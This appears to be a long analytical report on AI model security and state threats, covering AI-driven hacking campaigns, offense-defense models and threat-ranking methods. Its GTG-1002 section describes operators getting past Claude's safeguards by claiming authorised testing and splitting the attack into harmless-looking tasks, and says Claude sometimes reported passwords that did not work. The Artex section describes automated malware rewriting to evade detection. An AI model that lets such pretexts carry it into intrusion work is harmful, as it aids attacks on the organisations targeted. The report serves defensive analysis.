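The ranking warrants some caution. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and assessments to AI developers, and the paper acknowledges that Irregular could profit if people followed the paper's recommendations. One of the three, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote RAND's original report on the security levels. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias, and the experts, not the authors, supplied the rankings, but people who work in AI security are likely to want more of it.

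The strongest objection to strict security is that it could lose developers the lead it is meant to protect. Rosen, who supports stronger protection, accepts that it would slow the improvement of models and have a real economic cost. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead, and strict security slows their progress by 10%, or 1.2 months a year. If a theft would erase the whole lead and strict security would prevent it, the security is worth the delay once the chance of theft exceeds about 17% a year. If it slows progress by 30%, the chance has to exceed about 51%.

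Both figures depend on invented assumptions, and the calculation leaves out important considerations for and against strict security. A stolen model becomes outdated, so a theft may not erase the lead for long, and no set of measures prevents every theft. But a country that loses a model able to break encryption or help design weapons loses more than a few months' lead. Strict security for such a model could be worthwhile even if theft were quite unlikely.

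Developers can protect some models more strictly than others. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay published in 2026, proposes starting with the models that companies use internally. This would put the strictest controls on the newest models, where theft would do the most harm. A model with no outside customers is also easier to isolate. But researchers use these models to build the next generation, so the controls would slow the work that keeps the developer ahead.

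## Does the use of AI in hacking favour attackers or defenders?

AI helps both attackers and defenders, but for now it probably helps attackers more, especially against organisations that are slow to fix known flaws. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as an AI model finds it, while a defender still has to write a fix and install it. Defenders could gain the advantage if they learn to repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

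### More attacks and more repairs

Much of an intrusion is routine work, such as listing the computers on a network, trying passwords and reading files. AI agents can do a lot of this, so one skilled person can direct many intrusions at once. If five hackers each attack one target a month with a 5% chance of success, together they will average one success every four months. If agents let each hacker handle 20 targets a month at the same success rate, the group will average five successes a month. Even if using agents lowers the success rate to 2%, the group will still average two a month.

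Defenders can use the same models to search their own software for flaws. They have the full source code, they can search without worrying about being caught, and one fix protects every customer who installs it.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. One version cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals did and struggled with graphical interfaces. The result applies to both attackers and defenders, because defenders pay for tests like this and attackers do the same work without permission.

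### GTG-1002

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it calls GTG-1002, using its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

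The operators told Claude it was doing authorised testing for a security company and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

According to a reader's comment under Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), critics objected that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders would need to look for the group on their own networks. The comment also quotes Anthropic's report, which says the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools rather than custom malware. This partly answers the complaint, since there would be fewer distinctive files to publish, but it doesn't explain the missing addresses.

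The 80% to 90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how difficult it was. The human operators may have kept the hardest part, which was deciding what to attack and when to go further. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes claiming to have found passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the figure, but other companies have since documented campaigns run in much the same way, which makes the general account easier to believe.

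### The campaign resembling Midnight Blizzard's

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator with the handle "JackPoterz" who spied on Ukrainian and European military, diplomatic and defence targets. The operator's group sent deceptive messages, hijacked hotel Wi-Fi and took over WhatsApp accounts, and it used AI at nearly every stage.

The group also built a system that checked whether security products had flagged its malware and, if so, rewrote the code until they stopped flagging it. Security products often recognise malware by its signature, a pattern in the code that defenders have seen before. Evading each new signature used to take the attacker some skilled work. If a model can do that work in minutes, signatures alone will slow attackers very little.

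Anthropic says its attribution is "consistent with" public reporting on the hacking group Midnight Blizzard, a more cautious claim than saying the group did it. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the US government has linked the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The case for Russian state involvement therefore depends on whether Anthropic matched the methods to the right group.

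Anthropic found that a hacktivist and some criminals had run campaigns of similar difficulty. A year earlier, all of these campaigns "would have required many skilled operators and specialist knowledge", as CyberScoop quotes it. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer infer much about an attacker from how sophisticated the operation is. This also weakens RAND's scale of attackers, which assumes that a more capable operation needs more people and money.

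### Artex

Artex is a free hacking tool that a programmer known as Autumn-27 released in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security tests. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the tool connects to an AI model the user chooses, rather than including its own, and gives that model a command shell, a shared record of its findings, and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. Autumn-27 withdrew the tool in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate.

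The FBI issued an alert about Artex on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Most used Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's cheaper ones, which showed no noticeable safeguards when users described the work as a security test. American developers' safeguards therefore do little to limit Artex.

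iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) lists the main known campaigns.

| Campaign | Attacker | Scale | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of ConnectWise, a software supplier | Storm-0940, a China-aligned group, according to Microsoft | Attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations | At least 162 compromised |
| Foreign ministries, defence companies and others | Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, according to CrowdStrike | More than 200 organisations in 11 days | Nine confirmed break-ins |
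| South Korean banks | A Chinese-speaking attacker, probably an individual | Three banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| South Korean organisations | A gang, with seven suspects arrested | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen |

The ConnectWise attackers attempted to sign in to 2,250 organisations, according to an FBI statement quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026). Some reports say they got into all 2,250, but the FBI described only attempts. The 162 known compromises would be about 7% of the organisations.

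Vapor Panda's success rate is much less certain. The security company CrowdStrike saw the group at work inside nine organisations but said the group had probably compromised about 140, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). So the rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 70%. The increase in speed is clearer. A CrowdStrike executive said hackers typing by hand enter up to 40 commands an hour, while Artex sometimes exceeded 1,500.

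The agents still needed a person and benefited from earlier thefts. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes an attack on a Greek government body in which the operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of the body's mail directory. The copy contained authentication keys that nobody appeared to have changed since. The agent used them to forge an administrator's pass and read people's mail. An intelligence service may have years of stolen material like this, and agents let it find out with little effort what still works.

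In its own alert on 30 November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools at federal civilian agencies, other levels of government and critical infrastructure, but it gave no number and named no agency. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes CISA as saying that the tools change only the speed and scale of attacks, not the techniques attackers use or the flaws they exploit. A Google analyst told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement.

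According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that nearly autonomous agents attacked the government's systems in July. The agents mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. In a different case, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an operator's AI did the scanning by itself, but the confirmed damage came from his manual attacks.

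### The suspected breaches of US agencies

According to the New York Times, the China-linked hackers suspected of breaching US agencies in late 2026 used Artex. Much of the reporting rests on anonymous sources who don't fully agree.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Criminals and state-aligned hackers use Artex against governments and companies | The FBI, publicly |
| AI hacking tools have featured in incidents at federal civilian agencies | CISA, publicly |
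| Hackers breached an unclassified system that the CIA uses to analyse public information | Anonymous sources, to several news organisations |
| Hackers breached the FBI's national crime database | Anonymous sources; President Trump spoke of it as real |
| The hackers used Artex | Anonymous officials, to the New York Times |
| The hackers were tied to China | Anonymous officials, to the New York Times; China denies it |

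Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems* notes that the FBI's alert did not connect Artex to these breaches or blame China for them. CNN's sources said the CIA breach didn't appear to be related to the hack of the FBI database, according to WSOC-TV's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026). Both could still be the work of one group, or of two groups using the same free tool.

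The known damage is also limited. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (Volz, Pager and Barnes) reports that the CIA breach did not endanger classified material. Investigators have not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive from the other systems.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In its study *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), each model had a limit of 10 million tokens. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model.

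In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. Models have improved since then, so the best ones can probably do better now.

The simulated network had no staff trying to stop the attack and none of the usual defensive tools, and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. The university test used a real network, but its security staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked.

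These omissions matter because current AI attacks are conspicuous. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) says the tools sacrifice stealth for speed, and that Ireland's cyber security agency expects them to trigger decoys set up to catch intruders. An attacker who makes thousands of requests an hour is easier to notice, but this helps defenders only if somebody is watching and can act quickly. A detection system may raise an alert within seconds, but managers can take an hour to decide whether to shut down an important system.

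### Why more investment may help attackers first

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks. They found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the increase favours attackers if both sides had invested little, and defenders if both had already invested a lot. They suggested that AI could have this effect where it mainly scales up what people can already do.

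A simple version for software works as follows. Suppose a program has 10 flaws, and each side has the same chance *p* of finding any one of them. An attacker can use a flaw that it has found and the defender hasn't, so the average number of usable flaws is

10 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

This is largest when *p* is 50%. Better tools mostly help the attacker find new flaws when *p* is lower, but once *p* is higher, the defender has found most of the flaws too.

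The formula assumes that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it. In practice, the software maker has to write and test a fix, and then every customer has to install it. Let *f* be the share of fixes that customers install before an attacker reaches them. The average becomes

10 × *p* × (1 − *f* × *p*)

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if all fixes arrive in time | If 60% arrive in time | If 40% arrive in time |
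|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

If fewer than half of the fixes arrive in time, better tools on both sides keep helping the attacker, however good they get. Reaching the later, defensive phase therefore depends at least as much on how fast people install fixes as on how well AI finds flaws.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that the bottleneck for defenders is installing patches. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports, citing the New York Times, that Artex floods targets with attempts to exploit known flaws they haven't patched. Those flaws were already public, so finding them again wouldn't have helped the victims.

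Rushing to install fixes can break the systems they are meant to protect. A series of outages in November disrupted American air travel, banks and an internal National Security Agency network. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed them largely on the rush to patch and upgrade systems before hackers could attack them with AI tools, according to KSL's *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*. His explanation is plausible, though it suited an administration that wanted to calm the public. Attackers can cause harm without breaking in if fear of an attack leads defenders to make careless repairs.

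In a 2025 study for CNAS, Withers reached a similar view by a different route, judging that AI had so far mostly helped defenders but that newer capabilities could tip the balance towards attackers. The Artex campaigns are what we would expect to see if that happened, but they don't settle the question, because defenders rarely publicise the attacks they prevent, which makes successful attacks much easier to count.

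### Attacks on AI developers

AI makes it more dangerous for a developer to neglect its minor systems. Skilled hackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on the most valuable targets and left most old websites and forgotten test servers to automated scanners. Agents can search all of these with little effort. The FBI found Artex especially effective against overlooked systems such as supplier portals and employee apps, which can lead into a company's main network. Vapor Panda's targets also included US semiconductor companies, so the AI supply chain is already a target of such campaigns.

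AI agents help attackers less with stealing a frontier model's weights. An agent may gain privileged access within three hours, but getting the weights out can still take months, and using a tool that is easy to detect makes it harder to stay hidden for that long. A state could use agents to break in and then switch to stealthier methods, but software cannot raise a physical limit on outgoing data.

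Algorithmic insights are more exposed. An AI agent that gets into a developer's code or email can read thousands of documents and pick out the few that describe an unpublished technique. Until now, a thief needed an expert to choose them.

Frontier developers have one advantage over other companies, since they can use their newest models for defence before anyone else has them. But that exclusivity also makes the models more attractive to steal. A state that stole an unreleased model with strong hacking skills could use it to attack the developer, its suppliers or its customers.

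### Early access for defenders

Some developers let selected defenders use their strongest models before the public can. The best-measured benefit of this early access is the number of flaws found. Mozilla reported in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that one release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Because Firefox updates itself on most computers, many of those fixes probably reached users quickly.

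This is real progress, but the number of fixes doesn't show how many attacks they prevented. Some of the flaws may have been useless to an attacker, or so obscure that nobody else would have found them. A better test would compare break-ins at organisations with early access to those at similar organisations without it, but no such comparison appears to be public. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in most of October, but these figures don't settle the question either, because many of the known attacks used stolen passwords or old flaws, which a better flaw-finding model would not have removed.

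Early access also helps defenders only until attackers get an equally good model. If open and Chinese models lag in hacking by as much as Epoch AI estimated they lag in general ability, defenders have roughly three to seven months to find a flaw, write the fix and get customers to install it. A browser maker can do that, but a hospital or power company that can shut down its equipment for maintenance only once a year probably can't install the fix in time, even if its supplier had the model on the first day.

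## How can state threats be assessed and ranked?

An army or an AI developer can't prepare equally well for every attack, so it has to decide which threats matter most. Analysts do this by scoring methods of attack, estimating risks, sorting attackers by skill, or stating a judgement and how sure they are of it. These approaches assess different things and can rank the same threats differently.

### RAND's feasibility scores

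RAND's scores estimate only how likely a particular method is to work when an attacker of a given class tries it. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six worked on information security for governments, and six came from the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers and two specialists in insider threats.

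RAND collected first estimates, showed the experts the provisional scores and asked what they would change. It then held workshops where they could debate. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the 38 attack vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The final scores are therefore what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion, and nobody could recalculate them from the raw answers. RAND also disregarded any claim contradicted by recorded cases, such as a claim that criminals couldn't do something they had already done.

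Each score runs from 1 to 5, and each point covers 20 percentage points. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores RAND published in 2024:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
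| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Tapping communications | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no internet connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Working out the weights from a model's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
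| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

None of the 38 attack vectors gives an amateur (OC1) a better than 60% chance of success. Two vectors do for OC2, 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5.

A major criminal group is already good at most ordinary hacking, so extra resources improve that ability less. Six vectors gain two points between OC4 and OC5, and all of them involve people, buildings or isolated networks. They include getting a candidate hired, evading physical access controls and putting pressure on the whole organisation. A developer worried about top-priority operations would therefore benefit more from better vetting and physical security than from another software scanner.

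But these scores also deserve the least trust. The experts mostly agreed about conventional hacking and about attackers up to OC3. They agreed much less about physical access, human intelligence and isolated networks, and less about OC4 and OC5 in general.

RAND says eight vectors are probably out of reach for attackers below OC4, but its table lists nine. The extra one may be military takeover, which scores above 1 only for OC5 attackers. This threshold matters because RAND generally assigned a defence against a particular vector to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that vector.

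### What the scores leave out

RAND scored attackers' chances against an imagined average technology company with security at about SL1. Where a vector consists of beating a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumed the company had that defence. Reviewers reportedly put Anthropic and OpenAI near SL3, so the other scores probably overstate an attacker's chances against either company. Nobody has published a matching table for a target at SL3.

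A score of 1 is also easy to misread because it can mean one chance in five or one in a million. The difference is enormous for a theft that would cost a country billions.

The scores are hard to combine because multiplying them may count the same obstacle twice. RAND's experts were already supposed to consider whether the attacker could carry out any earlier attacks that a vector depends on. If a theft needs three independent vectors that each score 4 (a 60% to 80% chance of success), multiplying gives a 22% to 51% chance of completing all three.

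Finally, the scores go out of date. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly, including social engineering and all five AI-specific attacks. It gave distillation a score of only 2 for OC3 and OC4, but two years later Chinese companies were collecting millions of Claude's answers. Their campaigns suggest that the score is now too low, at least for an attacker who only wants to copy some of a model's abilities.

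For algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues changed the procedure. Two weeks before a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, they sent the participants worksheets asking whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce the risk. They then calculated "gap scores" comparing how capable the experts thought an attacker was with how strong they thought the defences were. A large gap suggested that a security level was too weak for the attacker it was meant to stop.

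Scores from the two studies can't be compared directly. Attacks through shared software code scored highly for every class of attacker in the insights study, but in the weights study the equivalent vector scored only 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2. Ideas may be easier to steal this way than weights, but the gap could also come from the studies' different experts and questions.

The choice of experts affects the results. Some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. Three of the 20 participants specialised in human intelligence and only one in supply-chain attacks, so a different panel might have been less worried about spies and more worried about suppliers.

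### Risk assessment by governments

A government has to consider both whether an attack would work and how much damage it would do. The standard American guidance for information systems is the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The analyst first rates a hostile source's capability, intent and targeting, which means how far it has singled out this organisation. Targeting is low for a hacker who scans every address on the internet and high for a spy who spends a year on one laboratory. The analyst then lists the attacks the source might carry out and the weaknesses that would help it. For each attack, the analyst estimates how likely the source is to start it and how likely the attack is to cause harm once started. Together these estimates give an overall likelihood, which the analyst combines with the impact to reach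 a risk level from very low to very high.

In the guide's sample tables for the last step, an event with a low likelihood and a very high impact is rated a moderate risk. A wartime strike on data centres might therefore get the same rating as some quite ordinary problems. The method works well for deciding what a single organisation should fix, but words such as "low" and "moderate" are too coarse to separate two threats that are both rare and severe.

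Britain's National Risk Register rates risks numerically, on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. It is the public version of a classified government assessment, and it covers floods, pandemics and accidents as well as attacks. For each risk, officials write and rate a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version they think could plausibly happen. For an attack, they estimate the likelihood from the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability.

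The 2023 edition of the register divides likelihood into five bands, with boundaries at 0.2%, 1%, 5% and 25%. Most of these bands cover unlikely events, which suits state attacks better than bands of equal width would. The likelihoods cover two years for malicious attacks and five years for other risks, so an analyst has to convert an annual estimate before comparing it with the bands. For example, a 10% chance each year is about a 19% chance over two years.

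A reasonable worst case helps officials plan, because a hospital or a data centre can prepare for a concrete scenario. It is less useful for ranking, because officials may choose different scenarios for the same threat. Whether they describe the theft of a single model or of everything a developer has could move the threat up or down the grid more than any new evidence would.

### Tiers of attackers

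The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, sorted attackers by what they can do with flaws. In *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), it described six tiers in three pairs.

| Tiers | What the attacker does | An equivalent attack on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Uses flaws that are already known | Breaking into an unpatched server at an AI developer |
| 3 and 4 | Finds new flaws | Using a zero-day, or discovering an input that fools a model |
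| 5 and 6 | Creates flaws, for instance by tampering with a product before the buyer gets it | Planting a backdoor through a supplier of training data |

A tier 6 state can also combine hacking with all its other military and intelligence resources.

This method places attackers in tiers based on evidence about their past operations. Defenders can use an attacker's tier to decide what kind of protection to buy. Installing patches promptly counters most threats from attackers in tiers 1 and 2, but it does nothing about a flaw that was already in a component when it arrived.

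The board assumed that only states would create flaws, because tampering with hardware or commercial software is expensive. AI makes that assumption doubtful. The lone researcher who may have planted a backdoor in DeepSeek's R1 would be in tier 5 by method but far lower by resources. RAND's scores also support this doubt. It gave criminal groups and insiders a 4 for compromising the supply chain of AI software, but only a 1 for planting a backdoor in an ordinary access-control system.

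### Judgements with stated confidence

Intelligence analysts often have too few cases to calculate a probability, so they weigh secret and public reporting and give a judgement in words. They can agree on the words and still disagree widely about the odds. In 1951 American analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

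Intelligence Community Directive 203 now gives US agencies a standard probability range for each phrase they use to express likelihood. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. The agencies that accused six Chinese companies of distillation wrote that Beijing was likely aware of it. If they followed this scale, they were allowing a 20% to 45% chance that Beijing was unaware.

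Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes the quality of the evidence behind the estimate. Analysts usually state it as low, moderate or high. Suppose an analyst gives two threats a 10% chance each, basing the first estimate on hundreds of similar intrusions and the second on one defector's account. The first estimate is unlikely to change much in the next month, but another defector's account could change the second to 2% or 40%. A government should prepare for both threats, and it would gain more from gathering information about the second.

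Surveys are a simpler way to collect judgements. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked US national security practitioners to rank the main threats that advanced AI poses to the country. Adversarial misuse of AI was in the top three for 72% of them, and security weaknesses in AI systems for 39%. These percentages measure how many people worry about a threat, not how much harm it would do. A threat could score 100% even if nobody ranked it first. The researchers collected the answers between April and July 2026, before the FBI issued its alert about Artex.

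### A worked ranking

The example below compares three threats to one country. All the figures are invented, and the losses are in billions of dollars.

| Threat | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival quietly steals a frontier model's weights | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| An enemy strikes data centres in wartime | 2% | 400 | 8 |
| Foreign companies distil the country's models | 95% | 8 | 7.6 |

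By expected loss, theft comes first and distillation last, though the three are close.

Suppose an official uses a five-by-five risk matrix instead. The boundaries between the likelihood bands are 5%, 20%, 50% and 80%, and those between the loss bands are 3, 10, 50 and 200. The official scores each threat by multiplying its likelihood band number by its loss band number.

| Threat | Likelihood band | Loss band | Matrix score |
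|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Weight theft | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Wartime strike | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Distillation has moved from last to first, although the estimates have not changed. The loss from the strike would be 50 times the loss from distillation, but its loss band is only two and a half times as high. Banding also shrinks distillation's advantage in likelihood, from about 48 times to five times, but by a smaller factor. Any strike with a loss above 200 gets the same band, whether the loss is 201 or 4,000.

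Expected loss has a weakness too, because its rankings can depend on uncertain probabilities. Lowering the estimated chance of theft from 10% to 5% reduces the expected loss from theft to 5 a year and moves it from first to last, yet no analyst could show from public evidence that 10% is the better estimate. In the matrix, the same change either leaves the score as it was or halves it to 4, depending on which category the official chooses for a chance of exactly 5%.

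Suppose we replace the single figure for the chance of theft with a range from 2% to 25%, with every value equally likely, and keep the other estimates fixed. Theft then ranks first about 74% of the time and last about 24% of the time. A report should therefore say that theft is probably the largest of the three risks but could easily be the smallest.

The official might still rank the strike first, because a government can absorb a loss of 8 every year, but a loss of 400 at once might cripple the economy or cause defeat in a war. Ranking by average loss treats the two as equal whenever their long-run losses are the same. A government that cares about surviving the worst year has good reason to give large losses extra weight, and it should state how much extra weight it gives them.

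### The case against risk matrices

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the main objections to risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than 10%. It can also rate the smaller risk higher. The errors are worst when likely events do little damage and unlikely ones do a lot, and a matrix can then do worse than chance.

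Many state threats follow that pattern. Distillation happens every day and does relatively little damage each time, while a strike on the country's data centres is rare and ruinous. Their expected losses can be similar, so their ranking depends mostly on where the assessors set the boundaries between the bands.

People who use matrices reply that the grid helps start a discussion, that a minister can understand it in a minute, and that officials have to write down what they think to fill it in. These are reasonable grounds for drawing the grid, but they do little to justify multiplying the band numbers and spending money in the resulting order.

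Better bands remove some of the problem. The British register's likelihood bands rise by a factor of about five at each step. If the loss bands do the same, for example with boundaries at 3, 15, 75 and 375, the official can add the band numbers, because adding equal steps is equivalent to multiplying the amounts. Over two years, theft then gets 4 + 4 = 8, the strike gets 3 + 5 = 8 and distillation gets 5 + 2 = 7. This is close to the order by expected loss, though theft and the strike tie.

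### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a flood, an intelligence service can choose its target by looking for weak defences. In another 2008 paper, on terrorism, Cox criticised the common risk formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. The formula treats the threat as a fixed number, but a real attacker changes its plans when the defender changes the target.

A small example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose a state has one team, which can target either a developer's weights, with a 30% chance of success, or its algorithmic insights, with a 60% chance. The weights are worth 100 to the state and the insights 40, and the developer would lose the same amounts. The state expects to gain 30 from targeting the weights and 24 from targeting the insights, so it chooses the weights.

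The developer then improves its defences and halves the chance of losing the weights. Trying to steal the weights is now worth only 15 to the state on average, so it switches to the insights, and the developer's average loss falls from 30 to 24. An analyst who assumes the state will keep targeting the weights expects the loss to fall to 15, and so credits the new defences with two and a half times their actual benefit.

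The usual approach is to model the attacker's choice. The analyst lists the attacker's possible routes, removes those a proposed defence would close, and asks which remaining route the attacker would prefer. This is better than assigning a fixed probability, but it requires knowing what the state values. A government that wants a model for hacking will choose differently from one that wants to train its own successor to that model, and outsiders may not know which they face.

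It also helps to separate the chance that a state will try an attack from the chance that the attack will work. RAND's scores mostly concern the second. They estimate how likely an attacker of a certain class is to succeed when it needs a particular method to reach the weights. They don't predict which country will attack this year, so a developer can use them without knowing what a foreign government intends.

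A defender can test the second probability directly by hiring a red team, a group of experts who attack the system. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks are much weaker evidence that the system is secure. If a red team fails in all of ten independent attempts, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A red team with a few weeks and a modest budget also resembles OC2 or OC3 more than a state, so its failure is little evidence of what 1,000 specialists could do over several years.

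### Missing operations

How often attacks occur is normally a good indicator of risk, but the public record contains only attacks that were discovered and disclosed. RAND notes that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The public learned the number two years later, when The Washington Post reported it from documents. RAND concludes that an analysis based only on detected operations would consistently underestimate advanced attacks.

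Counts of known attacks can distort a ranking because quiet attacks are missed more often than noisy ones. If all attacks were undercounted by the same factor, the ranking wouldn't change. But if investigators know of 40 distillation campaigns and detect 80% of them, there were about 50. If they also know of two thefts by a method they detect only 5% of the time, there were about 40. The record then shows 20 campaigns for every theft, when the true ratio is about 5 to 4.

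An analyst can correct for this only by guessing the detection rate, and the estimate depends heavily on that guess. The two known thefts imply about 40 in total if the rate is 5%, but about ten if it is 20%. When there are no known cases, as with state theft of a frontier model's weights, the method fails because zero divided by any detection rate is still zero.

RAND asked people who had seen secret cases, which is probably the best an open study can do. But experts who spend their careers on the most capable attackers may come to suspect them too readily. RAND's rule of rejecting claims that contradict known cases can also only catch scores that are too low, because the absence of a recorded attack doesn't show that a score is too high.

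### Intent that changes overnight

Intent can change much faster than capability, as Iran's strikes on the Gulf data centres showed. A sensible estimate of the risk of such strikes in January 2026 would have been badly wrong by 1 March.

Scenarios handle this better than a single annual figure. The 2% chance of a wartime strike in the example could come from a 4% chance of war and a 50% chance that the enemy would hit data centres if war came (0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02). Once a war starts, the chance of a strike rises to 50% and the expected loss rises from 8 to 200, far above either of the other threats.

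So the country needs one ranking for peacetime, another for war, and probably a third for a crisis that might turn into war. Some preparations have to start early even if they matter only in war, because they take too long to complete once a crisis begins, as building a second data centre would.

Planning around capability alone would avoid the problem that intentions change, but it would put close allies near the top of the list of threats. A compromise is to prepare for what any capable state could do to the most valuable assets, and to use judgements about intent for the remaining decisions.

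Threat estimates remain uncertain even when assessors use ranges and scenarios. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked their respondents for the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. That question concerns a different danger, but estimates for state attacks may well vary as much, since they also concern events with little public history. If a committee reported only the median, its members would appear to agree far more than they do.

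### Ranking adversaries asset by asset

A ranking is most useful when it covers one asset at a time, because states want different things and have different ways of getting them. A reader could build such a ranking as follows.

1. Choose an asset, such as model weights, algorithmic insights, a deployed model's reliability or the data centres that run it. Write down exactly what would count as a loss.
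2. List the states and state-linked groups that might attack it. For each one, ask what it would gain. A state without enough chips gains less from stolen weights, for example.
3. Judge what class of operation each adversary would spend on this asset, from OC1 to OC5, and how often it would try. A state capable of OC5 operations may consider this target worth only OC4.
4. Find the methods open to that class. RAND's scores are a starting point for weights, but lower them if the developer is better protected than an average technology company, and look for newer evidence on AI-specific attacks.
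5. Estimate the chance of a successful attack as a range, separately for peace, crisis and war. Note how good the evidence is.
6. Estimate the loss as a range too, including harm to people other than the owner of the asset.
7. Multiply the low figures together and then the high figures. Where two adversaries' results overlap, treat their order as uncertain.
8. Halve and double each estimate in turn. If one of them changes the order, look for better evidence about that one first.
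9. Imagine that the defences work and ask where each adversary would go next.
10. Decide in advance what would make you repeat the exercise, such as a new war, a stolen model, a successful red-team attack or a big improvement in AI hacking tools.

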